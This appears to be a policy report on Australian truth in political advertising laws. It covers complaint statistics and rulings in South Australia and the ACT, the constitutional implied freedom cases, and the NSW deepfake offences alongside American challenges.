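South Australia's electoral commission (ECSA) reviews its own work after each election. For 2022, ECSA's *Chapter 6* lists 117 allegations of misleading advertising, slightly fewer than the 122 complaints the commissioner, Mick Sherry, had mentioned to the federal committee. ECSA counted 38 in 2018. The ACT's law first applied to a general election in October 2024, and the ACT Electoral Commission's *Report on the ACT Legislative Assembly Election 2024* (2024) gives a total of 32. South Australia voted again on 21 March 2026, but no official complaint figures appear to be available yet.

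| Misleading advertising complaints | South Australia, 2018 | South Australia, 2022 | South Australia, March 2026 | ACT, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 38 | 117 | Not available | 32 |
| Led to action by the commission | 15 | 24 | Not available | 1 |
| Requests to stop publishing | 9 | 11 | Not available | 1 |
| Requests for a retraction | 7 | 9 | Not available | 1 |
| Dismissed because there was no breach | 9 | 83 | Not available | 31 |
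| Too little evidence to assess | 14 | 10 | Not available | Not given |
| Prosecutions | 0 | 0 | Not available | None reported |
| Time to decide | 85% of election complaints of all kinds within five business days | Five-day target missed in most cases, for complaints of all kinds | Not available | 16 days for the upheld complaint, no figure for the rest |

ECSA gives no total for breaches, so the South Australian figures for action are the number of complaints minus those that ECSA dismissed or could not assess. They include a few warnings and other remedies, and in 2018 some complaints led to more than one kind of action.

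Officials can evidently sort the complaints, and they reject most of them. In the ACT, most complaints failed because the advertisement did not purport to state a fact. In a few others, the commissioner accepted that the advertisement made a statement of fact but did not find it inaccurate and misleading. It is harder to tell whether officials sorted the complaints correctly, because the election reports give totals but not the disputed wording. The Australia Institute has asked the ACT commission to publish its reasons when it finds an advertisement misleading. Reasons for dismissals would be at least as useful, since 31 of the 32 decisions were dismissals.

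John Rau, a former deputy premier and attorney-general of South Australia, said in an interview published by the Susan McKinnon Foundation that a record can prove whether a politician said certain words, but people can still argue about what the politician meant. The one complaint that succeeded in the ACT concerned what a politician had said. A Labor advertisement attributed to Leanne Castley, the deputy leader of the Canberra Liberals, the statement that women "should definitely not be allowed abortions". Her actual position was that women should not readily be able to obtain an abortion on request, according to Ng (2025), in *Submission to the Inquiry into the operation of the 2024 ACT Election*. Many voters might see little difference between the two positions, but an official could compare the advertisement with Castley's words.

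Complaints in South Australia tripled between 2018 and 2022. Of those with enough evidence to assess, 15 of 24 led to action in 2018 and 24 of 107 in 2022. ECSA dismissed the rest. The share dismissed could have risen because parties used complaints to harass each other, or because voters misunderstood the law. ECSA mentions "common misconceptions" about it, such as the belief that a statement need only be misleading to break it.

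The ACT's 32 complaints are also more than they seem, because the territory had about 322,000 enrolled voters. That is roughly one complaint for every 10,000 voters, the same rate as in South Australia in 2022. Ng found "very few complaints" in the ACT, but she relied on interviews with politicians and party officials, before the commission had released its count. They reported making only three complaints between them, so most of the 32 came from other people.

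At that rate New South Wales would receive about 550 complaints, far more than the estimate based on seats, which is double South Australia's workload. Two elections are too few to show which estimate is better, but they make the NSW Electoral Commission's worry about volume more reasonable than it seemed from South Australia's numbers alone.

The Australia Institute's *Truth in political advertising* (2024) reassures readers that ECSA "only needs about five staff" for all election complaints. Sherry had five in 2022 and had already said that was too few, in InDaily's *‘Stress, anxiety’: SA electoral staff worn out running three polls* (2022). The ACT commission received $301,000 for enforcement in the 2023–24 budget, borrowed an experienced official from ECSA and hired another person to work on misleading advertising. These sums are small for an election budget, though the process they funded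 upheld one complaint.

### One claim from October to March

A disputed claim about electricity in the 2018 South Australian campaign took five months to correct. Steven Marshall, then the Liberal opposition leader, first made the comments about his party's energy plan in October 2017. Labor complained, and Sherry found the comments misleading, but he did not rule until the last week of the campaign. On Wednesday 14 March 2018 Marshall declined to withdraw them. He told reporters that his party was talking to the commission and would keep promoting its plan, according to SBS's *SA parties chided for 'misleading' claims*. The Liberals apologised the next day, though InDaily's *Campaign Diary* (2018) considered it only "sort of" an apology. The Liberals won the election on Saturday 17 March.

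Sherry had also ruled against a statement by a Labor senator, Alex Gallacher, after a Liberal complaint. Gallacher retracted it on the Wednesday in the exact terms of the law, which shows that a party can comply within hours if it wants to.

Jay Weatherill, the Labor premier who lost that election, was probably thinking of the same case when he told Ng about a complaint over electricity prices. As he remembered it, Labor complained about two months before the vote, and the Liberals ignored the ruling, which came a day before the vote. According to the press reports, which also mention the apology, the ruling came at least three days before the vote, so the process worked slightly better than he recalled. It still did little for people who had heard the claim since October and had already voted or made up their minds.

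The correction came even later in the Adelaide by-election of March 2024, when the Liberals posted their retraction of the "GP patient tax" claim less than an hour before the polls closed, AAP reported. By then it was useful mainly as a warning to parties at future elections.

The ACT had South Australia's experience to draw on and a much smaller caseload, but its one successful complaint also took most of the campaign to resolve. The commissioner, Damian Cantwell, ruled on 17 October 2024 on a complaint lodged late on 1 October. Labor published a retraction the next morning, the day before the election on 19 October. Early voting had been open since 8 October, and nearly 59 per cent of voters used it, so many people had voted before they could have seen the retraction.

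The chair of a parliamentary committee later asked Cantwell why this had taken so long. The ACT Electoral Commission's *Answer to question taken on notice* (2025) lists the steps but does not separate the time spent on the facts from the time spent on procedure. Staff found the advertisement and Castley's original statement and looked for documents to confirm the complaint. They wrote to the advertiser, waited for a reply, then wrote again to ask where and how the advertisement had run. After that, they applied the legal test and specified the retraction. Staff often waited more than a day after each letter because the advertiser needed time to give a considered answer.

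ECSA describes the same exchange of letters and says it can decide quite quickly once it has everything it needs. It depends on complainants for evidence because it cannot carry out substantial investigations itself. In 2018 it closed some files unresolved because the complainant never supplied enough information.

More staff would therefore shorten only part of the process. Weatherill said a party that expected to lose would try to delay the ruling until it was too late to matter, then look for some trivial error by its opponent so that both sides looked equally guilty. Delaying would be harder if replies had a fixed deadline, after which the commissioner would decide on the available evidence. Ng recommends clearer time limits, though she accepts that some complaints are complex and that both sides need a fair hearing. The federal government's 2024 bill allowed its panel two days for an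 initial decision, but nothing in either commission's record suggests that this limit would be easy to meet.

### When a party refuses to accept a ruling

In 2022 one South Australian party refused outright to publish a retraction. It disagreed with Sherry's decision and had detailed advice from a King's Counsel (a senior barrister). Ng's interim report, published by the Susan McKinnon Foundation, treats the refusal as unprecedented and describes compliance as good overall. The summary of findings in her final report repeats that compliance is good but leaves out the refusal.

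The refusal exposes a gap in South Australia's law. The commissioner can find a breach on the balance of probabilities, that is, if one is more likely than not, but a court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, even to order a retraction. If a party refuses a request, the commissioner must either drop the matter or prove it to the much stricter standard in the middle of an election. Weatherill said that opponents of Labor had "thumbed their noses" at rulings because their lawyers advised them that little would happen. He thought the courts should be able to enforce a commissioner's direction, and that if they already could, the process was too hard to use.

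Smaller disputes also became more common in 2022. ECSA reports that parties argued over the content of a retraction or how they had to publish it, which sometimes delayed publication by several days. The South Australian Act does not define "advertisement", so parties also cited competing dictionary definitions to argue that a social media post was not one. The ACT's Electoral Act likewise defines "electoral advertisement" only for campaign finance rules, so Cantwell relied on the Macquarie Dictionary and remained unsure whether the offence covered social media posts or recordings of live interviews. New South Wales could avoid this argument by defining the term.

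There appears to be no record of a ruling at these elections being officially reversed. In the ACT, people who disagreed with rulings complained that they had no way to appeal. Independents for Canberra, a new party, had objected to Labor's claim in an advertisement that the Liberals had only ever formed government with the help of independents. Leigh Cox, the party's campaign director, told Ng that it complained three and a half weeks before the election and received a decision only a day or two before polling. The party thought the decision was wrong but had no time to contest it. Complainants, as well as advertisers, need a way to challenge mistakes, because wrongly dismissing a complaint leaves a false claim in circulation.

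The placement of the Castley retraction was also disputed. Nick Tyrrell, president of the Canberra Liberals, said the advertisement had run on prime-time television during the Australian football grand final, while Labor issued the retraction on social media. Cantwell had asked for a retraction on the same platforms as the advertisement and was satisfied that Labor had complied. He ruled two days before polling, so the ban on broadcasting election advertisements in the last days before a vote may explain the difference. Ng recommends that parties publish retractions in the same place and time slot as the original, and that parliaments with a truth in political advertising law abolish the broadcasting ban.

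### Whether voters lost trust in the commission

The NSW Electoral Commission fears that judging political claims would make people doubt its impartiality. ECSA's surveys of voters test this more directly than politicians' opinions do. In 2014, 93 per cent of voters thought ECSA had run the election impartially. The figure fell to 79 per cent in 2018 and rose to 85 per cent in 2022. The share who thought it was biased stayed at about 4 per cent.

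When trust fell in 2018, the reason voters most often gave was that electoral boundaries had been redrawn unfairly, so the fall does little to support the commission's fear. Trust rose in 2022, when complaints about advertising tripled. The rulings are therefore unlikely to have greatly damaged the commission's reputation. The figures are weaker evidence of how voters would react to a ruling that dominated a campaign, because many of those surveyed may not have known that the commission made such rulings.

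The parties' trust in the commissions matters too. ECSA's surveys do not measure it, but Ng's interviewees in both South Australia and the ACT thought their commission had kept its reputation for impartiality. Weatherill thought the role had, if anything, improved ECSA's reputation. Sherry warned in AAP's *Policing truth in campaign ads 'difficult'* (2022) that the work often drew officials into partisan debates, but he had told InDaily a few months earlier that the commissioner should remain responsible for managing the complaints. He objected to the burden and the lack of staff, whereas the New South Wales commission does not want the task on any terms.

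### What Ng's interviewees said

Ng published her final report in December 2024. The Susan McKinnon Foundation, a democracy and public policy organisation now called McKinnon, commissioned and funded it. The foundation says Ng conducted 34 interviews. Most were in South Australia, with others in the ACT, New South Wales and Victoria. She spoke to current and former premiers, ministers, other members of parliament, electoral commissioners, party officials and civil society groups. The ACT's commissioners declined to assess their law because they were still analysing the election, so her findings about the territory rest on interviews with politicians and party officials.

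Her main finding is that the law has "undoubtedly changed the face of electoral campaigning in South Australia". Party officials there work with lawyers and the premier to check the wording of every advertisement. Weatherill said Labor's secretariat would not approve any election material without a written brief of evidence for its claims. His predecessor, Mike Rann, said the *Electoral Act* was "a constant consideration" when advertising agencies pitched ideas to him, and that colleagues dropped claims they did not expect to get past the commission.

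Neither former premier thought the fines were the main reason. Weatherill considered bad publicity a real deterrent, because a party has only about four weeks to campaign and an official finding that it misled voters could fill the news for one of those days. But a small error can hurt a party as much as a serious lie, because both produce the same headline, so he wanted commissioners to have discretion to ignore trivial mistakes. The law already requires a statement to be misleading "to a material extent", so his complaint may be more about how commissioners have applied the test than about its wording.

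The ACT interviewees said that the law had not changed how their parties checked advertisements, and that they had already made sure their claims were accurate. Ash van Dijk, Labor's ACT secretary, noted that almost all its advertisements quoted their sources. He and Tyrrell both doubted that the penalties would deter a well-funded campaign. Andrew Braddock, a Greens member, thought parties had made fewer wild statements in 2024 than before, but one politician's impression of one campaign is weak evidence.

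Ng also looked at parties in places without such a law. They told her they tried to be accurate because being caught lying is embarrassing, but their checks varied, and they generally consulted lawyers only about negative advertisements that might be defamatory. The contrast with South Australia is the best evidence in her study that the law changes how parties prepare advertisements, but it does not show how many false claims they still publish.

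She found signs that South Australian parties had used complaints as a political weapon in 2018 and 2022, fewer signs of this before 2014, and none in the ACT. Her interviewees in both places agreed that the law had not discouraged legitimate speech. Their agreement is limited evidence, because former premiers and party officials have lawyers and long experience of campaigning. An independent candidate who dropped an accurate criticism to avoid trouble would be a better witness, but such people are hard to find.

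The interviews have other limits. Politicians have an interest in describing their own parties as honest, and few would admit to planning a lie that the law then prevented. Some were recalling campaigns from many years earlier. The foundation's support does not make the findings wrong, and Ng reported evidence both for and against the law. But the study can show only what experienced people believe the law does. Weatherill doubted that parties would publish an enormous amount of false material without the law, because the media would expose them.

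Many of Ng's 25 recommendations address the failures already described. Ng recommended keeping the ban limited to statements of fact, because a wider one would be harder to enforce and to defend in court. It should cover online advertising, deceptive AI-generated material and third-party campaigners such as unions and business groups. The regulator should be able to order a platform to remove a false advertisement if its author cannot be found or refuses to retract it. Fines should be higher than those in South Australia and the ACT but depend on a party's size, and an offender could also lose public funding.

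She considers an electoral commission a suitable judge if it has enough funding, and suggests an independent panel or a new body as alternatives. She also recommends banning or severely limiting push polling, a step that would address Aitchison's experience in 2023 more directly than the petitioners' law would. Her call to remove time limits from the existing laws is puzzling in South Australia's case, because section 113 already applies all year.

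Even with all these changes, a law would be hard to enforce against unsigned material. Van Dijk told Ng that during the 2024 campaign someone had delivered letters to a whole suburb, falsely warning that the government would demolish the houses and build apartments. Nobody had authorised the letters, so Labor could not find anyone to complain about. The Point's *South Australians have truth in political advertising laws. Why doesn’t everyone else?* (2026) describes South Australia's law as covering only officially authorised advertisements. The Act does not exempt anonymous advertisements, but a commissioner cannot ask an unknown person for a retraction.

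### What the ACT's inquiry concluded

A committee of the ACT Legislative Assembly spent 18 months reviewing the 2024 election and published its final report, *Inquiry into the operation of the 2024 ACT Election*, in June 2026. Ng, who wrote the main study, gave evidence. So did Weatherill, one of her interviewees, who by then worked for her funder, McKinnon, as executive director for democracy and engagement. He told the committee that truth in political advertising laws had discouraged "some of the worst excesses of lies", but that parties could use vexatious complaints to tie up their opponents.

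It also heard from opponents. Mark Fletcher, a doctoral researcher at the Australian National University, argued that the law encourages parties to replace checkable claims with opinions and predictions. A party can still say its opponent "will do something awful", because nobody can prove this false. Another submitter, Matt Watts, thought that honest campaigners would face more red tape while determined liars ignored the law. Labor's compliance with the Castley ruling is slight evidence against Watts's view, but the anonymous letters support it.

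The committee heard that the ACT was poorly prepared for AI. The commission said it would have had no recourse if someone had raised concerns about AI use during the 2024 election, according to Fenwicke (2025), in *ACT Government not ready to update laws to tackle AI deepfakes*. Ethan Zhu, a student researcher at the same university, warned that it might be impossible to disprove a deepfake until after the vote. This fear is reasonable, given that the commission needed 16 days for a simple misquotation. Zhu still opposed a total ban on generative AI in campaigns because he saw benefits in it and a place for parody.

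Fletcher thought lawmakers should address the underlying deception rather than AI. He pointed out that campaigners can also use Photoshop, look-alikes and voice mimics, and that the Canberra Liberals had used a mimic in 2024. The committee moved partly in this direction by recommending that the government consider banning the use of candidates' names and likenesses without their consent. It treated a Tasmanian law that applies during election periods as a useful starting point. Such a ban would cover a fake however someone made it. But if it included names, it could also stop a party from naming an opponent in an advertisement about her actual voting record. Ng had warned that it would be hard to enforce, because malicious users of AI would not ask for consent and officials might never identify them.

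The committee reached no conclusion on whether the existing truth in political advertising law worked, and recommended neither repealing nor strengthening it. It wanted to narrow the definition of "electoral matter", on which the offence depends. Fletcher had argued that the current definition covers even a sign saying "Democracy Sausages This Way", which points voters to a barbecue at a polling place. The federal definition, which the committee preferred, covers only material whose dominant purpose is to influence votes. Adopting it would spare community groups some paperwork, but would also give advertisers another way to argue that the ban did not apply.

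### The deepfake ban at its first general election

South Australia's ban on deepfake advertisements was in force for the election of 21 March 2026. It is unclear whether anyone complained under it or whether the commissioner asked anyone to withdraw a deepfake. ECSA's *Candidate Briefings* (2026) show that it was still explaining the older offence, in section 113, to candidates before the campaign.

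Tara Cheyne, the ACT's attorney-general, said in December 2025 that her government would watch how campaigners used AI at other elections before changing its own law. New South Wales has copied much of the South Australian ban and will use it for the first time at a general election in March 2027. The Electoral Commission of South Australia could help both governments by reporting deepfake complaints separately from complaints about false statements, and by publishing how long it took to decide whether AI had made the material.

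A low number of deepfake complaints would not show that the ban had worked, since campaigners might not have planned to use deepfakes. A change in total complaints since 2022 would also be hard to interpret. The Indian Sun's *Deepfakes and Robocalls outlawed ahead of SA's 2026 election* reports that the state also banned automated campaign calls and most political donations before the vote. Parties with less money may have bought fewer advertisements, which would give people less to complain about.

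### Workable, but does it deter?

The record supports a modest version of Browne's claim. Officials in both places have applied the law without visible loss of public trust, and parties have usually complied. This is enough to answer critics who say no official could separate facts from opinions. But a commissioner who needs two weeks or more to rule on a disputed claim cannot be relied on to correct it before people vote, and New South Wales would probably have many more claims to judge.

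The evidence for deterrence comes mostly from South Australian politicians who say their parties check advertisements more carefully because of the law. Their accounts deserve some weight because they are detailed and come from people who approved the advertisements. The complaint figures cannot confirm these accounts, because a rise in complaints might mean that parties are lying more, that people know more about the law, or that parties have hired staff to look for errors. The ACT provides even less support for deterrence, since its parties said they had changed nothing.

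A stronger test would compare state and federal election advertisements in South Australia, because the ban on false statements of fact covers only the state ones. In 2022 the two elections were only about two months apart. Researchers could collect the advertisements that the same parties showed to South Australians in each campaign, remove anything that identified the election, and ask independent checkers to count the false factual claims. If the law deters false claims, the state advertisements should contain fewer of them.

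State and federal campaigns differ in other ways, so the researchers would need to make the same comparison in New South Wales, where neither kind of election has such a law. A larger gap between state and federal advertisements in South Australia than in New South Wales would be good evidence that the law deters false claims. The researchers would also have to count misleading predictions and insinuations. If they counted only false statements of fact, a party that changed "will introduce a death tax" to "could introduce a death tax" would appear more honest while leaving voters with much the same fear.

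## Whether the Australian Constitution allows these laws

A truth in political advertising law could be invalid even if it were popular and workable, because the High Court can strike down a state law that restricts political communication without sufficient justification. In April 2026, eight days after the New South Wales deepfake ban took effect, the court struck down Victoria's rules on political donations on those grounds. Nobody appears to have challenged the deepfake ban yet. The ban applies only during election periods, so the first serious challenge may arise from the 2027 campaign.

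### Where the implied freedom comes from

The Australian Constitution contains no general guarantee of free speech, but in *Australian Capital Television v Commonwealth* (1992), six of the seven High Court judges found that it implied a freedom of political communication. Sections 7 and 24 require the people to choose the members of both federal houses directly, and the judges reasoned that people cannot do this properly unless they can discuss politics without undue government interference. According to a paper published by the Queensland Parliament, the Court then struck down parts of a 1991 federal act that banned some political advertising on radio and television during election periods. The act gave parties free airtime instead, but reserved 90 per cent of it for those already in parliament.

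Both sides of the New South Wales dispute can use this reasoning. If the freedom exists so that people can make a real choice, a law against deceiving them may support it, but such a law damages the freedom if it also stops true statements or fair criticism.

The freedom limits what parliaments and governments can do, but it is not a personal right. A satirist could not use it to sue Facebook for deleting her video. But if the NSW Electoral Commission prosecuted her under section 189A, the ban on deepfakes of real people, she could argue that the section was invalid. The court would consider the section's effect on political communication in general, not only its effect on her.

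The freedom also protects discussion of state politics, although it comes from the rules for federal elections. In *Stephens v West Australian Newspapers* (1994), the High Court applied a defamation defence based on the freedom to an entirely state matter (Carney 1995).

### The questions a court asks

The High Court of Australia's *Hopper v Victoria* (2026), the judgment on donations, restates the test as a series of questions:

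1. Does the law effectively burden communication about government or politics?
2. Is its purpose legitimate, meaning compatible with the system of representative and responsible government that the Constitution requires?
3. Is the law "reasonably appropriate and adapted" to that purpose, in a way that is also compatible with that system?

A law that burdens political communication is valid only if its purpose is legitimate and the burden is justified. Governments can usually name a legitimate purpose for an election law, so most cases depend on whether the government can persuade the court that the burden is justified.

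Many judges divide justification into three parts. The law must be suitable, meaning that it has a rational connection to its purpose. It must be necessary, meaning that no obvious and practical alternative would work as well with less restriction. It must also be adequate in its balance, meaning that the harm to political communication does not outweigh the benefit. Some judges, including the present Chief Justice, Stephen Gageler, have preferred to apply the broader wording directly, though they consider much the same things.

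### A ban that failed and a register that survived

In 2012 New South Wales banned political donations from anyone not on an electoral roll. Twomey (2012), in *The Application of the Implied Freedom of Political Communication to State Electoral Funding Laws*, records that the ban covered donations to parties, candidates, members of parliament and third-party campaigners. It stopped all companies, unions and non-citizen residents from donating. The state defended the ban as an anti-corruption measure.

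In *Unions NSW v New South Wales* (2013), the High Court accepted that preventing corruption was a legitimate purpose but struck down the ban on political donations from anyone not enrolled to vote. Roth and Gotsis summarise the ruling as finding that the ban was broad and not obviously directed at corruption. A candidate would have broken the law by accepting even $50 from someone not enrolled, a sum too small to buy a minister's favour.

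*LibertyWorks v Commonwealth* (2021) had the opposite result. LibertyWorks, a libertarian think tank, had organised a conservative conference in Sydney with an American group. It challenged a federal law requiring people to register if they engaged in some kinds of political communication on behalf of foreign organisations. The High Court agreed that the duty to register burdened political communication, but upheld the law by five judges to two. The law let LibertyWorks hold its conference and invite anyone it liked, as long as the public could find out about the foreign connection.

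A duty to disclose is generally easier to justify than a ban, so *LibertyWorks* supports section 189B, which requires AI labels, more than it supports section 189A. But the majority in that case may be less secure than it looks, because two of its five judges have retired, while both dissenting judges, Gageler and Michelle Gordon, are still on the Court.

### The Victorian ruling of April 2026

Victoria had capped donations from any one donor to a party or candidate at $4,000 over a four-year election cycle, which had risen with inflation to $4,970. But a party could receive unlimited money from its "nominated entity", a body set up to hold assets for it. Only Labor, the Liberals and the Nationals had one. The Liberals' entity, the Cormack Foundation, had net assets of nearly $90 million in June 2024. Paul Hopper and Melissa Lowe, who both stood as independents in 2022, argued that this arrangement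 breached the implied freedom.

Victoria conceded that it could not justify one part of the scheme, which set easier conditions for entities that parties appointed before July 2020. The judges agreed, but found that they could not remove the faulty words without rewriting the rest, so they struck down the whole of Part 12 of the state's *Electoral Act*. A week later, the Victorian Electoral Commission announced in its *Statement about High Court decision* (2026) that it could not pay parties their public funding or enforce the donation rules until Parliament passed a replacement. AUSPUBLAW's commentary *Money, It's a Hit* described the case as a reminder that even carefully drafted rules can entrench the major parties.

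Small parties do not always win such cases. In *Babet v Commonwealth* (2025), the High Court upheld a federal rule that prevented the United Australia Party, which had given up its registration, from registering again before the next election.

*Hopper* raises the risk for a government that passes a law before working out how to justify it, although it did not change the test. If New South Wales adopted a truth in political advertising law that covered unions and independents but exempted registered parties, it would have to justify the difference with evidence. The ruling is less of a threat to the state's other election rules. Victoria's donation rules depended on shared definitions, but the two AI offences are largely self-contained, so a court could strike down either offence without affecting the rest of the *Electoral Act*.

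### A ban on false statements of fact

Section 113 of South Australia's *Electoral Act* would be easy to defend if the implied freedom did not protect false statements at all. The High Court does not appear to have directly decided whether it does. Ray (2021), in *Disinformation, Deepfakes and Democracies*, concludes that false political speech probably has some protection, because the High Court has applied the freedom to defamation law, which is mostly about untrue statements. A practical reason for protecting some false speech is that a law against it can also deter candidates from making true claims they may be unable to prove.

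The leading decision on a law of the kind the petitioners want is *Cameron v Becker* (1995), in which the Supreme Court of South Australia considered a prosecution under section 113. Justice Olsson, with whom Justice Bollen agreed, appeared to hint that false statements fell outside the freedom. But he also asked whether the section was reasonably appropriate and adapted to its purpose, and upheld it.

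The ruling binds lower courts in South Australia. Courts in New South Wales would normally follow another state's appeal court on a constitutional question unless they thought it plainly wrong, but they would have good reason to reconsider this one. Olsson wrote only three years after the High Court first recognised the freedom. The High Court reformulated the test in 1997 and changed it substantially in *McCloy v New South Wales* (2015), which introduced the questions about suitability, necessity and balance. The High Court has never ruled on a modern truth in political advertising law, and *Cameron v Becker* does not bind it.

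The result would probably be the same today. Helping people base their votes on accurate information is a legitimate purpose, and a ban on materially misleading falsehoods is suited to it. Opponents could argue that a voluntary code or publicly funded fact-checking would restrict speech less. The state could reply that neither would work as well, because a party can ignore both.

Section 113's limits disappoint many campaigners, but on balance they would help the state in court. The section leaves parties free to publish opinions, predictions and true statements, and its fines are small. A court might also give some weight to the South Australians interviewed for the Susan McKinnon Foundation, who said the section had not chilled free speech.

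New South Wales could lose this advantage by writing a tougher law. Prison terms, a ban on misleading predictions or a rule that advertisers must prove their claims would increase the burden the state had to justify. A wide right for parties to sue each other would also increase it. Ray argues that a law is more likely to breach the freedom if parties can use it to decide elections through litigation.

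Ray also thinks general laws against misinformation would burden free speech too heavily and make the media, platforms and ordinary citizens more cautious. His objection is much weaker against a law that covers only election advertisements.

### The opposition's case against the deepfake ban

Most of the parliamentary debate about the AI offences in March 2026 concerned the implied freedom. Alister Henskens, speaking for the opposition, argued that the offences would breach it and proposed a defence of substantial truth or fair comment. NSW Parliament also lists opposition amendments in the Legislative Council, which agreed to none of them.

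Jenny Aitchison answered that such a scheme must not have "a chilling effect on lawful political communication" and that the bill met this standard. That is the right standard, but her quoted answer mostly asserts that the bill meets it. In NSW Parliament's *Legislation Review Digest No. 43 of 58* (2026), the committee that checks bills for their effect on personal rights commented on a change to the offence of failing to vote, which carries a $110 fine, but not on the AI offences, which carry up to six months in prison. The lack of comment is not evidence that the AI offences are valid, because a court would decide that for itself.

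Section 189A clearly burdens political communication. It bans the communication itself, during the weeks when political speech matters most, whereas the donation cap in *Hopper* only left candidates with less money to spend on it. The government's stated purpose, to protect elections from misinformation made with AI, is almost certainly legitimate, so the dispute would be about whether the section covers too much.

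Henskens's proposed defence draws on defamation law. Suppose a minister announces in writing that she will close a hospital, and an opponent uses AI to make a video of her reading the announcement aloud. Section 189A appears to ban the video because she never did so, even though the video would not mislead voters about her policy. A defence of substantial truth could protect the publisher. A defence of fair comment could protect a video of the state treasurer juggling banknotes, if it expressed an honest opinion about a real budget.

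The defence could also protect deepfakes that the ban ought to stop. A party might publish a realistic video of Chris Minns confessing to corruption and call it fair comment on his record. A court would have to decide whether his record supported the comment, which is the kind of political question the government wanted to avoid. The defence would be safer if it applied only when a reasonable viewer would know the real person had not done what the video showed. The hospital video would then need a clear label.

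The government has better arguments than the one Aitchison gave. The ban is likely to last about 20 days, the person depicted can consent, and anyone who wants to criticise the treasurer can still use a cartoon, an actor or plain words. Ray adds that the subject of a deepfake has no practical way to correct the record, because people either believe the video or do not, whereas politicians can debate a false claim about a death tax. He overstates the contrast, because Labor struggled to answer the death tax claims in 2019 and Catherine Connolly won the Irish presidency despite a deepfake. Still, a fake released the day before a vote would be very hard to answer.

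The short duration is only a partial defence, since the advertising ban that the High Court struck down in 1992 also applied during election periods. The government's reliance on other methods also has a limit, because a cartoon may make the same point as a realistic parody, but not with the same force.

Section 189B is easier to justify. It lets people publish a realistic AI video of an invented nurse if they label it, so the burden resembles the disclosure duty in *LibertyWorks*. Its weak points are the possible prison term and its application to private individuals, who may not know that an AI picture they post needs a label.

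### Satire

Neither offence has an express defence for satire, and the general defences would rarely protect someone who makes a realistic parody. Few politicians would consent to a film that mocks them, and the innocent-publisher defence does not cover the film's maker.

Section 189A is most open to challenge where it bans jokes that deceive nobody. Such jokes do not spread misinformation, so banning them does little for the government's stated purpose. Similarly, in *Unions NSW*, the state had banned harmless donations along with those that might corrupt. A challenger could also point to an obvious alternative in the same act, since the Assembly limited section 189B to material that a reasonable person would take for real but did not limit section 189A in the same way.

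Ray's draft offence includes a defence for labelled satire, which would avoid most of this problem. He considered satire part of the constitutional problem because a law against deepfakes would also burden their legitimate uses. The government could object that people can cut a label out of a video before they share it. That would justify requiring a label that is hard to remove, but it is a weak reason to punish the person who published the labelled original.

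A court might try to save section 189A by interpreting it narrowly. It could hold that a video "purports to be" a depiction of a real person only if it is presented as genuine footage. That reading would protect obvious parody, but it fits the wording poorly, especially since Parliament wrote a test of realism into section 189B. In *Hopper* the judges refused to redraft a law to preserve it. The outcome would depend largely on whether a later court regarded an exception for satire as interpretation or as a new defence that only Parliament could add.

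The NSW Electoral Commission, which must consent to any prosecution, could reduce the risk by declining to pursue harmless jokes. A comedian would still have to trust the commission's judgement before publishing, and might drop the joke instead.

### Challenges in Minnesota and California

Parody was also central to the main American cases. In 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. California then passed one law against distributing deceptive election content and another that required large platforms to remove or label it. Kohls and others sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, ruled against both laws. He found that the first breached the free speech right in the First Amendment to the United States Constitution and the second conflicted with a federal statute protecting platforms from liability for what users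 post. It is unclear whether an appeal has changed either result.

California's law exempted labelled parody, but the label had to be at least as large as the biggest text in the video, which meant it would have filled the screen on Kohls's video. New South Wales could learn from this if it adopted Ray's defence, because satirists get little protection if the label they must use ruins the joke.

Minnesota's ban has lasted longer. Kohls and a state legislator asked a court to suspend it, but the court refused, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2025. The appeals court found that Kohls could not challenge the ban because it covers only deepfakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe, which excluded his labelled parody. The platform X brought a separate challenge in April 2025. According to Roth and Gotsis, the court had not decided it by 21 April 2026, and no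 later ruling appears to be available.

Australian judges can learn from the reasoning in these cases, but they would not apply the same rules. The First Amendment gives individuals an express right to free speech on almost any subject. American courts usually presume that a law restricting speech because of its content is invalid, unless the government proves that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The Australian freedom is an implied limit on government power. It covers only political communication, and any restriction on it must have a proportionate justification. Ray notes that the leading judgment in *LibertyWorks* did not accept that Australian courts must apply strict scrutiny, the American standard, even to laws that restrict speech in advance. Mendez's ruling on platforms is even less relevant, because it depended on an American statute.

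### Which ban is easier to defend

There is a respectable argument that the deepfake ban is constitutionally safer than a ban on false claims. It prohibits one technique for a few weeks and leaves people free to express any opinion about any politician by other means. It also carries less risk of the state favouring one side, because no official has to decide whether a party's account of its opponent's tax policy is accurate. A law like South Australia's restricts the content of political argument all year and empowers an official to ask a party to withdraw an advertisement mid-campaign.

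The argument for the ban on false claims is stronger than the argument for the deepfake ban, at least as Parliament has written the two laws. Section 113 targets deception, and a court has already upheld it. It applies to satire only if the advertisement also makes a false and materially misleading statement of fact. Under section 189A, a person can go to prison for a true message or a joke that nobody believed. Jeff Pope, the Australian Electoral Commissioner, also had doubts of this kind about a complete ban on deepfakes.

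A deepfake ban limited to material that a reasonable person would believe might be easier to defend than either. It would keep officials out of most arguments about policy and would not cover obvious parody. New South Wales could do this by adding section 189B's realism test to section 189A, but it is very unlikely to do so before the election because Parliament's last scheduled sitting day has passed.

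## How far deepfakes mislead voters, and whether labels help

Several of the petition's backers believed that AI had made misleading political material more dangerous. They could be right if deepfakes are common, if people believe them more readily than other lies, if they change votes, or if they make people doubt genuine recordings. Researchers know a fair amount about whether people believe deepfakes, but much less about whether deepfakes change votes.

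### How common political deepfakes are

The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, compiled by a laboratory at Purdue University in Indiana, held 114 political deepfakes when it opened in January 2024 and 2,201 by 20 April 2026, the oldest from 2017, according to Roth and Gotsis. This probably exaggerates the growth in deepfakes, because the researchers also had two more years to find old ones. *Political Deepfakes Are Growing in Influence* (Schonauer 2026), a summary of a Guardian report, provides better evidence of growth. By April 2026 the laboratory had catalogued more than 1,000 English-language posts since the start of 2025. If both totals count the same things, almost half the collection is less than sixteen months old.

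The database is a poor guide to how many deepfakes exist. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024) introduced it as a collection of "politically-salient" deepfakes, so someone has to judge which ones matter. According to Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, the researchers gathered them by hand, mainly from English-language social media and news sites, and used each case to find others. Roth and Gotsis found only one Australian entry, an image of the Victorian politician Georgie Purcell that a media outlet had altered to make her clothing more revealing. They listed several others that the press had reported but the database lacked, including a 2020 deepfake of Annastacia Palaszczuk, then premier of Queensland.

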